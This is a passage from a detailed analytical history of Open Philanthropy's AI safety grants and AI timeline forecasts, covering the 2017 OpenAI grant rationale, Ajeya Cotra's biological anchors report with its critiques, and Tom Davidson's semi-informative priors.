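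More generally, if the chance of early arrival is *p* and the grant does *k* times as much good in that case, the early case accounts for *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*) of the grant's expected value.

| Chance of early arrival | Three times as much good | Nine times | Thirty times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 23% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| 30% | 56% | 79% | 93% |

Staff did not publish a multiple, but they gave two reasons for a high one. If AI arrived early, safety work in general would matter more, presumably because fewer people would have had time to prepare, and OpenAI would be especially influential. If each effect tripled the grant's value, the combined multiple would be nine. Only the second reason is specific to this grant, since the first applies equally to a grant to MIRI or a university. Staff did not explain why early arrival would make OpenAI especially influential. The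 likely reason is that a laboratory leading the field in 2017 would have had less time to fall behind.

The argument depends heavily on Karnofsky's probability. At a 10% chance and a multiple of nine, early arrival accounts for half the value of the grant. At the 1% that he held with high confidence, that share falls to 8% with the same multiple, and staff would have had to justify nearly all of the grant by what it might achieve later.

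Staff also wrote that they were willing to invest a lot for a small chance of a very large impact. Karnofsky called this approach "hits-based giving" in a December 2017 talk (contractor's transcript in GiveWell 2018). His example was the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of research on improved crops, which many people credit with starting the green revolution. He said it would be fine to try ten things like that and have one succeed. Grants that bet on transformative AI arriving early are riskier than this, because if it arrives late, all of them lose the part of their value that relied on early arrival, however many the funder made.

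The argument's 10% estimate and its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates, both uncertain, also came largely from the same people. Staff wrote that they had made the choice largely on their technical advisors' views. By March 2017 Amodei, one of the three advisors behind the 10% estimate, worked at OpenAI, as did Christiano. Staff disclosed that both men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A reader who distrusts the advisors' judgement about either the estimate or the choice has some reason to distrust the other, though this doesn't make either one wrong.

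#### Did the grant bring the date closer?

In the worked example, the arrival date of transformative AI is fixed. A grant to a laboratory that is trying to build transformative AI might bring that date forward, and some critics later argued that this grant had contributed to a dangerous race. Staff did not discuss the possibility in the writeup, which has no section on risks and reservations, although the writeups on MIRI and several smaller grants do.

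The direct effect of the money was probably small, since $30 million is 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had committed. The effect of an endorsement from a major safety funder, which may have encouraged people to work at OpenAI, is harder to estimate. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later asked Karnofsky about the grant, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else being equal. He didn't think this was the only consideration, and he pointed out that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

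### The difficulty of planning ten years ahead

Open Philanthropy also gave an argument for the grant's size that does not depend on how likely advanced AI is to arrive early. Staff found it very hard to predict or plan ten or more years ahead. They expected that working closely with OpenAI would help them understand and react to a wide variety of situations. They thought this much more likely to have the impact they wanted than supporting any single line of research, or any other project aimed at one scenario and one risk.

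Suppose a research project does ten units of good in one of five equally likely futures and none in the others. Its expected value is two. A relationship that lets the funder do three units of good in any of the five has an expected value of three, although it never does as much good as the project at its best.

Staff gave the same reason for much of their other work on AI. They were trying to build a field and a culture that could respond to many possible situations, and they put this ahead of any particular research. They thought OpenAI's importance to AI as a whole also made the partnership a good opportunity for field-building.

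This argument is just as strong if the chance of early arrival falls to 1%, and it should be especially persuasive to a funder with no idea of the date. It supports the grant to OpenAI less clearly, though. If transformative AI is forty years away, close ties with a leading laboratory of 2017 may be worth little by then, while a community of safety researchers could still be training its successors. The difficulty of planning is a good reason to build a field regardless of when the AI arrives. To justify a grant to OpenAI several times larger than any other, staff also had to assume that OpenAI would remain important, which is more likely if the AI arrives early.

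A funder can doubt all plans beyond ten years and still rely on a probability for the next twenty, because thinking that early arrival is likely enough to matter doesn't require much idea of what it would look like. Karnofsky's estimate was only a minimum, and he had never claimed to know which methods would succeed or who would develop them.

### A criterion for the whole programme

Open Philanthropy used the window more widely than the two writeups suggest. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to people interested in effective altruism, Dewey (2017) said the organisation increasingly thought it could make the biggest difference if timelines were short. A "major criterion" for its work was therefore whether the work would be useful if AGI arrived within about twenty years. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, naming the year because staff would otherwise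 keep saying "20 years" as time passed. He seems to have used "AGI" and "transformative AI" loosely.

The criterion makes the advisors' objection to Agent Foundations much more serious. If research is useless in a scenario with a 10% chance and equally useful in all others, it loses a tenth of its expected value, which is hardly enough to reject a proposal. But if early arrival would otherwise supply half the value, as in the nine-to-one example, the research loses half.

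Dewey thought field-building was among the best ways to have experts ready on short timelines, though he granted that its long-run benefits were more obvious. Fields take a long time to grow, but PhD students in machine learning already had many of the necessary skills, and a grant could get them working on safety straight away. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2017 would finish with about fourteen years left to work on the problem before the end of 2036.

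He also feared that transformative AI might come by surprise, when few people had spent much of their careers thinking about its long-term consequences. He thought good outcomes were much more likely if such people had already been working together and criticising one another's ideas for a while. Unlike the leverage argument for OpenAI, this one does not depend on the funder guessing which laboratory will be ahead.

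#### The MIRI renewal

Open Philanthropy still funded some work that did not meet the criterion. In October 2017, it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). The grant came sooner than staff had planned and provided $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 rate.

Staff gave two main reasons for making a large grant to MIRI, neither of which concerned timelines. An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a result within Agent Foundations that had been part of the 2016 review. Staff had also made several other AI grants by then, so they worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

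After considering the advisors' opinions, staff were still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but they now thought there was a much more robust case that it had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. They did not revisit the 2016 consensus about early arrival through deep learning. If that consensus was right, this chance came mostly from scenarios in which transformative AI arrived later or by another route. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund work poorly suited to the twenty-year window while its programme officer was calling usefulness within that window a major criterion.

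### The other writeups

In most writeups from these years, Open Philanthropy argued for the grantee without using an AI timeline. The largest grant justified this way was $5,555,550 over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and would establish the subject within academic AI. The history of philanthropy also influenced staff, because successful efforts to build a field had very often included funding new academic centres.

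Staff gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one relevant technical advisor would think it had a reasonably good reputation. They were comfortable putting probabilities in a writeup, but evidently saw no need to include one for the arrival of AI.

The timeline may still have affected this grant indirectly. Staff had discussed funding with Russell several times, but they began to discuss a new centre more concretely after deciding to make AI a major priority for 2016. Karnofsky considered the 10% estimate important to that decision. The writeup refers readers to the organisation's blog for the general case.

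The Future of Humanity Institute received its grant in the same month as OpenAI. In Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), staff justified the grant by citing Bostrom's originality, the quality of the institute's other researchers and its lack of financial reserves. They also valued its technical collaboration with DeepMind but, unlike in the OpenAI writeup, did not connect the value of ties with a leading laboratory to the possibility that advanced AI would arrive early.

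Staff gave much the same reasons for three four-year university grants from 2017. They wanted top researchers to work on AI safety, mainly so that talented students would follow. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a grant to Yoshua Bengio's deep learning group, MILA, and two McGill University professors. Staff left Bengio free to change his projects because AI safety was a relatively new area of research. They had some disagreements with Percy Liang of Stanford about which problems were most promising, but they kept his research directions relatively open too. Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan of Berkeley planned to study how badly specified goals lead robots astray, and Open Philanthropy let them adjust their focus as they went. This flexibility fits the argument about the difficulty of planning, although staff did not mention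 an AI timeline in years.

A grant to the economist Robin Hanson fits the twenty-year forecast least well. Hanson planned to spend three years studying a world in which AI comes from the steady accumulation of software and no single group controls it. Karnofsky had been moving towards the opposite view, that a few general methods might be enough. Open Philanthropy did not think Hanson's scenario was necessarily the most likely and worried that it might later look "foreseeably very unlikely". Staff thought the risk was worth taking because they wanted people to analyse many scenarios. They gave no date or probability for any scenario.

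The strategy and policy grants were more experimental. Dewey told his audience that Open Philanthropy did not really know how to build this field, because no academic discipline had people with all the relevant skills. Open Philanthropy gave Yale $299,320 for research on the global politics of AI led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. It described the work and expenses in a few sentences and placed the grant within its AI focus area. Even the $32,000 grant to AI Impacts, whose calculations Muehlhauser had used in his review of timelines, was for "strategic questions" about AI risk, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017).

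Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 in 2016, largely because the institute had organised an impressive conference on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* describes a 2017 grant that funded technical and administrative help for CHAI.

| Grantee and year | Amount | Role of the twenty-year window in the writeup |
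|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2016 | $100,000 | None |
| Robin Hanson, 2016 | $277,435 | None |
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 | A point against the Agent Foundations research |
| CHAI, 2016 | $5,555,550 | None; general case on the blog |
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30,000,000 | A reason for the size of the grant |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2017 | $1,995,425 | None |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2017 | $2,400,000 | None |
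| Percy Liang, 2017 | $1,337,600 | None |
| Levine and Dragan, 2017 | $1,450,016 | None |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, 2017 | $403,890 | None |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3,750,000 | None |

These eleven grants total about $47.8 million, 63% of which went to OpenAI. Only the OpenAI and 2016 MIRI writeups mention the twenty-year window as a reason, so it was rare among the grants, but it appears to have been a reason for most of the money. Excluding OpenAI, the MIRI grant makes up about 3% of the total.

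Open Philanthropy's approval rules are one reason not to infer much from the absence of a timeline in a shorter writeup. In the talk that GiveWell published, Karnofsky said he and Cari Tuna approved grants under what he called the 50/40/10 rule. For about half of the money that a programme officer recommended, they had to be convinced themselves. For another 40%, they only had to see why someone with more knowledge might support the grant. For the last 10%, the officer didn't really need to make a case, provided the approvers saw no major red flags. Some grants may therefore never have had a full written argument in which a timeline could appear. The rule is unlikely to explain why staff did not mention a timeline in the long writeups on CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, where they argued in detail.

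In the same talk, Karnofsky was vaguer about dates than he had been in 2016. He said staff had "no idea when this might happen or if it will ever happen", but thought there was a decent chance of it within their lifetimes. He wanted some people to have spent their entire lives preparing, a much longer horizon than twenty years. He added that Open Philanthropy was examining how reasonable it was to expect very powerful AI within a lifetime, and trying to make more specific predictions that it could check over the coming years.

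## 2020: the biological anchors draft

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) was the most detailed work on the question Karnofsky raised in 2017, whether to expect very powerful AI within a lifetime. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on his staff, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) and when someone would be able to pay for it. She estimated the computation using "biological anchors", which are comparisons with biology, for example with the work a human brain does. Her median estimate was about 2050.

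Cotra wrote most of the report before July 2020 and released it that September as four online documents, totaling over 200 pages with appendices. She called it a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. In the announcement post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she wrote that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread the key graphs on Facebook or Twitter.

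The project grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, although Cotra stressed that the conclusions were her own. Amodei had also advised Karnofsky on the 2016 estimate, so the two estimates are not entirely independent. Cotra's is much easier to check because she published her spreadsheets and code, so anyone who disagreed with an assumption could replace it.

### What the report forecast

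Cotra counted software as transformative AI if it would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, from about 3% a year to about 30%. At 30% a year, the economy doubles in under three years. This definition makes Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution measurable. It is also more demanding than his detailed definition in one respect, since cheap machine labour would not qualify unless it led to that growth.

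To make her cost estimate concrete, Cotra considered a single machine learning model that would have this effect once people ran many copies of it. She thought such a model would have to either replace human workers across a large part of the economy or act as an automated scientist and quickly develop some other transformative technology.

Laboratories were already building their best systems by training single large models, but transformative AI could also come from many smaller systems working together. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force route. In a summary of the report, Epoch AI suggested treating the date for this route as a "soft upper bound" on the date for transformative AI in general.

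In Cotra's model, the chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that the compute it requires is affordable in that year.

- Affordable compute is the most that anyone would spend on a single training run, multiplied by the number of FLOP a dollar buys.
- Required compute is the amount needed with the methods of 2020, divided by the gain from algorithmic progress since then, down to a floor.

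Cotra used a single projection for affordable compute but a wide probability distribution for required compute, so nearly all the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive comes from uncertainty about how much compute it requires.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra needed an estimate of how much computation a brain performs, which her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had investigated for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020) used four methods. First, he estimated the computation needed to simulate the brain's known mechanisms, mainly the signals that cross synapses. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. Second, he scaled up from parts of the brain, such as the retina, whose work computers can already imitate. Third, he used the brain's energy supply to calculate a limit on how many bits it can erase, since erasing a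 bit takes a minimum amount of energy. Fourth, he considered how much information the brain's cells can pass to one another. His central estimate was about 10^15 FLOP per second, with great uncertainty.

That is an estimate of the hardware needed to run something as capable as a brain. Like the estimates Muehlhauser collected in 2016, it leaves out the difficulty of writing the software. Cotra's model includes that difficulty as the computation needed for training. Training uses computation and data to produce a program that nobody would know how to write by hand, so the difficulty of creating the software depends partly on how much computation training takes.

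Cotra guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, or about three or four words for a language model. She based the factor of ten partly on a brief investigation by Christiano, which found that human-made devices tend to use between ten and a thousand times as much energy as their counterparts in nature.

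Cotra then estimated how many parameters (numbers adjusted during training) the model would have. Ordinary neural networks use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. She thought a transformative model would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second to keep up with human speech and reactions. She settled on about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

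The compute needed for training then follows from a formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the FLOP per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* × *P*^α is the number of data points the model has to learn from, which Cotra estimated from machine learning theory and past training runs. Her central value for α was 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. *H*, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

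### Horizon length

Training works by making small changes to a model and keeping those that help. The horizon length, *H*, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change helped. A model that predicts the next word of a text can be scored after every word, so its horizon is about a second. If a model works on a proof for two subjective years and the proof can be checked only at the end, the horizon could be two years. The formula multiplies everything else by *H*, so a horizon a thousand times longer means a thousand times more compute.

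Cotra thought short horizons would be enough for a good deal of valuable work, including customer service, routine programming and repetitive factory work. She argued for long horizons on the grounds that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Existing models learned far less efficiently. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language.

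Standard training methods had not become much more efficient in decades, so Cotra thought researchers would probably have to train models to learn well, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution had selected animals for this ability over generations lasting months or years. Telling which of two models learns better might take a similar amount of experience.

Cotra gave several reasons why the horizon might still be much shorter. Human supervisors can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn a long chain of reasoning as separate short steps. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, whose matches last around 20 minutes, learned to play very well with a horizon of about two minutes.

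If a model needs a mixture of horizons, the average depends heavily on the mix. Cotra considered a simple example with tasks lasting from one second to 32 years, in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 subjective minutes if the share is 80%, and over four years if it is 20%. She had found the case for long horizons the most persuasive when she started, but ended up very uncertain. The people she talked to also disagreed about this, which seemed to be an important reason they disagreed about timelines.

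Cotra divided the possible horizon lengths into three ranges and treated each as a separate anchor. Short horizons last up to about 17 minutes, medium ones from about 17 minutes to about a week and a half, and long ones from about a week and a half to 32 years.

### The six anchors

The other three anchors use different facts about biology. The table gives Cotra's figures for all six, with the weight she put on each as the best guide to the least compute a successful training run would need. The last two columns give her assumptions about algorithmic progress.

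| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000 times |
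| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000 times |
| None of these is enough | 10% | – | – | – |

Later summaries do not always match these figures. Epoch AI, for instance, gives the short-horizon anchor 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the billion seconds (about 32 years) a person takes to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, a 2021 post about this part of the report, estimates that this much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra raised the anchor's median a thousandfold because machines had needed far more experience than people to learn comparable skills, and because babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution.

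The lifetime anchor implied a substantial chance that companies could already have trained transformative AI. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra argued that rich companies would already have spent far more than that if doing so would have produced transformative AI. She therefore ruled out training requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and raised the lifetime anchor's median to 10^28 FLOP.

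The genome anchor is based on a long horizon but far fewer parameters. Evolution searched through genomes rather than directly through all possible brains, and a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network, but she thought the genome might indicate how much of a model's learning must happen over long horizons.

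Cotra considered a hypothetical model, somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, trained to learn new video games as fast as a person does. Under her neural network assumptions, training it would cost about $200 million, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. Under the genome anchor, it would cost less than $3 million, and she took the absence of such models as substantial evidence against that anchor.

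The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by the nervous systems of all the animals that lived between the first neurons and modern humans. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor resembled a nematode worm, with about 10^21 alive at a time, each performing 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the roughly 10^16 seconds that the period lasted. Critics pointed out that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, which might take many times more computation. Cotra had conceded that her total could be too low, but she left it unadjusted partly because researchers could improve on evolution, for example by using much smaller populations.

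#### The remaining 10%

Cotra treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default, assuming a model somewhat larger than the brain, ordinary methods and no shortcuts around long horizons. She gave an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough, then added 10% for the evolution anchor. The last 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Existing training methods might not find a transformative model at any affordable scale, or the model might have to be far larger than a brain.

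Cotra gave a 10% probability that transformative AI would need more computation than any of her anchors implied. She thought a reader could reasonably raise this to 25%, but did not see how anyone would defend 50%. Machines had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution took. By her count, AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution, which should have made it only about as capable as a tiny jellyfish. She also doubted that experts had good grounds for confidence that a training run almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable would fail, since few of them had ever considered one. When calculating dates, she assumed that if none of the anchors was high enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

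### From compute to a date

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025. She assumed spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, which would itself grow at 3% a year. She based the 1% limit on government projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. She also assumed the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of about a million.

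These assumptions are enough to estimate a date for the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight. By Cotra's slightly optimistic figure, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so it would buy about 4 × 10^17 in 2025, and a billion dollars would buy 4 × 10^26. The compute requirement starts at 3 × 10^34 FLOP and halves every two years until it reaches its floor of 3 × 10^31 in about 2040.

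| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training run | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $6 billion | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2044 | 7.8 × 10^19 | $430 billion | 3.3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

Affordable compute exceeds the amount required in about 2044. Spending has reached its limit by then, assuming the American economy was $21 trillion in 2020. The same calculation gives about 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2036 for the short-horizon anchor, 2042 for the genome anchor and 2063 for the long-horizon anchor. The median requirement for the evolution anchor remains unaffordable throughout the century.

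These dates are all somewhat earlier than the report's because each trend here runs at full speed until it hits its limit, while Cotra had the trends slow down gradually. The calculation still shows why her overall median falls where it does. By the date for medium horizons, the total includes half of that anchor's 30%, most of the 35% on the three anchors that need less compute, and a little of the weight on long horizons, which adds up to close to 50%.

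### The results

Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance that somebody could afford the necessary compute before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, according to Epoch AI. The probability reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052.

These are probabilities that compute will be sufficient, and Cotra adjusted them to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She thought they were too high for the near term, because researchers with enough compute might still lack the right data or run into unexpected problems. She thought they were too low for later years, because people would have time to discover methods that need less compute. She guessed that the two errors roughly cancelled out around the middle of the century and rounded the median to 2050.

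A straight line between the 10% and 50% years gives a probability of about 20% by 2036. Her near-term adjustment implies a lower figure, perhaps about 15%. Either would meet the "at least 10%" that Karnofsky gave in 2016 for the same year.

Cotra also tried more aggressive and more conservative assumptions, and considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, suggested reading these dates as something like a 90% confidence interval for the median. The range for the arrival of transformative AI is much wider. Even on the best-guess settings, the model gave a 10% chance by 2031 and a chance of more than 20% that the compute would still be unaffordable in 2100. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022.

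### Objections and replies

Holden Karnofsky relied on the report more than on any other forecast, and wrote on Cold Takes in 2021 that he found it the most informative one about transformative AI. In a comment on the announcement, an enthusiastic reader compared Cotra's framework to climate models, which scientists use instead of just extrapolating from past temperatures. Other readers doubted that the framework could support any date estimate.

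#### Hardware trends

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the forecast depends heavily on hardware trends, and the worked example supports this. If the price of computation halves every five years instead of every two and a half, the date for medium horizons moves from 2044 to about 2063. If prices stop falling in 2030, the median requirement is still unaffordable in 2100. Cotra used the biological comparisons to estimate how much computation is needed, and ordinary economic forecasts, to which she gave much less space, to estimate how quickly it would become affordable.

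Cotra assumed that both spending and hardware prices would eventually level off rather than follow past trends forever. Readers could also enter their own hardware forecast in her spreadsheet. That is a fair answer to objections to the model's structure, but it does not make 2050 a more reliable prediction. To accept that date, a reader has to accept several decades of falling prices as well as the anchors.

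Cotra did not expect data to be the bottleneck, though she was far from certain. The reader who compared her framework to a climate model replied that one could still use it if data were the bottleneck, by raising the estimate of required compute and replacing the rate of algorithmic progress with a guess about how fast data collection would improve. This makes the framework more flexible, but its forecasts would then depend partly on that guess.

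#### Algorithmic progress

Cotra warned that she had researched algorithmic progress less than the other main inputs. Her chief source was a 2020 study of image recognition systems by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation successive systems needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Programs for solving a standard set of optimisation problems improved at a similar rate between 1996 and 2017. An older study of six fields, as Christiano summarised it for her, implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

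Cotra assumed that the compute needed to train a transformative model would halve every two to three and a half years, which was slower than the historical rate for image recognition. Researchers had competed directly to reduce the compute needed for image recognition, and she doubted they would progress as quickly on a transformative model, which nobody had yet built. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the historical rates, and that some readers would want to adjust them in the other direction.

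For the medium-horizon anchor, the floor matters more than the halving time. If the requirement halves every 16 months in the worked example, it reaches its floor in 2033 instead of 2040, but the date remains 2044 because affordable compute is still too low. Removing the floor as well brings the date forward to about 2039. The limit of a thousandfold improvement is therefore doing much of the work, and it had even less historical evidence behind it than the rate. Later data showed that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

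#### The choice of weights

Cotra said that the weights depended on intuitions that would differ from person to person, and they did differ a good deal. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* describes how one critic changed the weights, added some considerations, and then thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later recalled setting each parameter in the spreadsheet to what he believed and getting a median of around 2030. Another early reader dropped the genome anchor, moved weight from long horizons to short and medium ones, assumed less spending, and arrived at about 2055.

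People who agree on the framework can therefore still disagree by 25 years. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that they start with a date and choose parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo has denied doing this and says that working with the model changed his intuitions. Even if the sceptic is partly right, using the framework has some value, because two people with different dates can find out whether they disagree about, say, horizon length or how much a company would spend.

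#### Yudkowsky and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published the best-known attack on the report in December 2021, an essay titled *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that people, including Hans Moravec, had for decades used the brain's computing power to predict when advanced AI would arrive, and that the method had failed before.

His deeper objection was that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) and illustrated the objection with Cotra's nematodes. In his example, worms being eaten by other worms and scientists working in a laboratory are such different ways of designing something that it would be strange to estimate how much computation one needs from how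 much the other uses.

In the dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that the model already allows for algorithmic progress, with the computation required halving every two to three years, and that anyone who finds this too slow can change it. Yudkowsky objected that advanced AI would probably come from new kinds of methods, and that a steady rate of improvement in existing methods could not predict how much computation those would need. The study of image recognition measured how much less computation newer systems needed to match AlexNet, but it could not show how much the methods of 2012 would have needed to do what only later systems could. Cotra had considered breakthroughs separately from steady progress, but she had no comparable data on how often they happen.

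Karnofsky answered later that month. He was sympathetic to parts of the essay but thought most of it attacked assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. She had not claimed that transformative AI would come from scaling up the methods of 2020, or that it would arrive as soon as the compute became affordable. He developed the defence in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on Cold Takes, where he accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had pointed out but still found the method useful. It can set a bound if some brute-force approach to building the AI would probably work at a price people could eventually pay. A new kind of approach would matter mainly because it would make the AI cheaper and so bring it sooner.

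This is a good defence of the claim that transformative AI is more likely than not this century, provided that hardware keeps improving and the anchors are not all far too low, but a much weaker defence of 2050 as a median. If Yudkowsky was right about new methods, the model's errors would tend to make its dates too late, and Cotra's guess that early and late errors cancelled out around 2050 would need separate support. The bound also does little to rule out an early date. Cotra's main evidence against one was that companies could afford training runs larger than AlphaStar's but had not yet trained a transformative model, and this applied only to the methods and budgets of 2020.

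## 2021: two staff estimates by other methods

Two more Open Philanthropy researchers published timeline estimates in the spring of 2021. In March, Tom Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, using little more than the length and scale of the effort to build it. In April, Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computation Cotra had used, estimated a 65% chance that AI systems able to seek power would be feasible by 2070.

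### What 64 years of failure imply

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns how many AI researchers there are, how much compute they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give in 2021 to AGI being built by a certain date.

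The answer is a prior, a probability assigned before considering more specific evidence. It is "semi-informative" because it draws on the history of technology but leaves out what AI systems can do, how they work and when experts expect AGI. By AGI, Davidson meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He focused on 2036 so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate.

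He started from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The rule estimates that chance at 1/2 before the first trial and at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. After 64 years without success, the estimate is 1/66, which implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

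Davidson thought this much too high. Anyone applying the rule in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. He therefore replaced the 1/2 with a lower first-trial probability, *f*:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

His preferred value for *f* was 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364, so the chance of another failure is 363/364. The chance of failure is 364/365 in the following year, and so on to 378/379 in the sixteenth. Multiplying these fractions gives 363/379, or about 0.958, because the other terms cancel. The chance of AGI by 2036 is the remaining 4.2%.

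In this example, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. If they had not reduced it at all, the answer would have been 5.2%. Someone who expected the work to take centuries should not be surprised that it has taken more than 64 years. Davidson concluded that the failure so far can't by itself justify a probability much below 5%. Anyone with a lower figure must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or must be relying on evidence that he left out.

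The same rule makes very late dates likely. With *f* at 1/300 and one trial a year, the chance of success doesn't reach 50% until about 363 years after 2020.

### The choice of reference class

The result depends mainly on *f*. If *f* is 1/1000, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.5%; at 1/100 it is 8.9%, and at 1/50 it is 12%. Davidson used four reference classes, groups of past or present projects that resemble AGI in some respect, to look for a reasonable value.

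| Reference class | What it suggests for *f* | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservatively 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
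| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The best data are on the conjectures, which resemble AGI least. For the class Davidson considered most relevant, he listed 11 scientific and technological achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, which he tried to correct for in the conservative estimate of a 25% chance of success within a century. He called all four arguments fairly weak, settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

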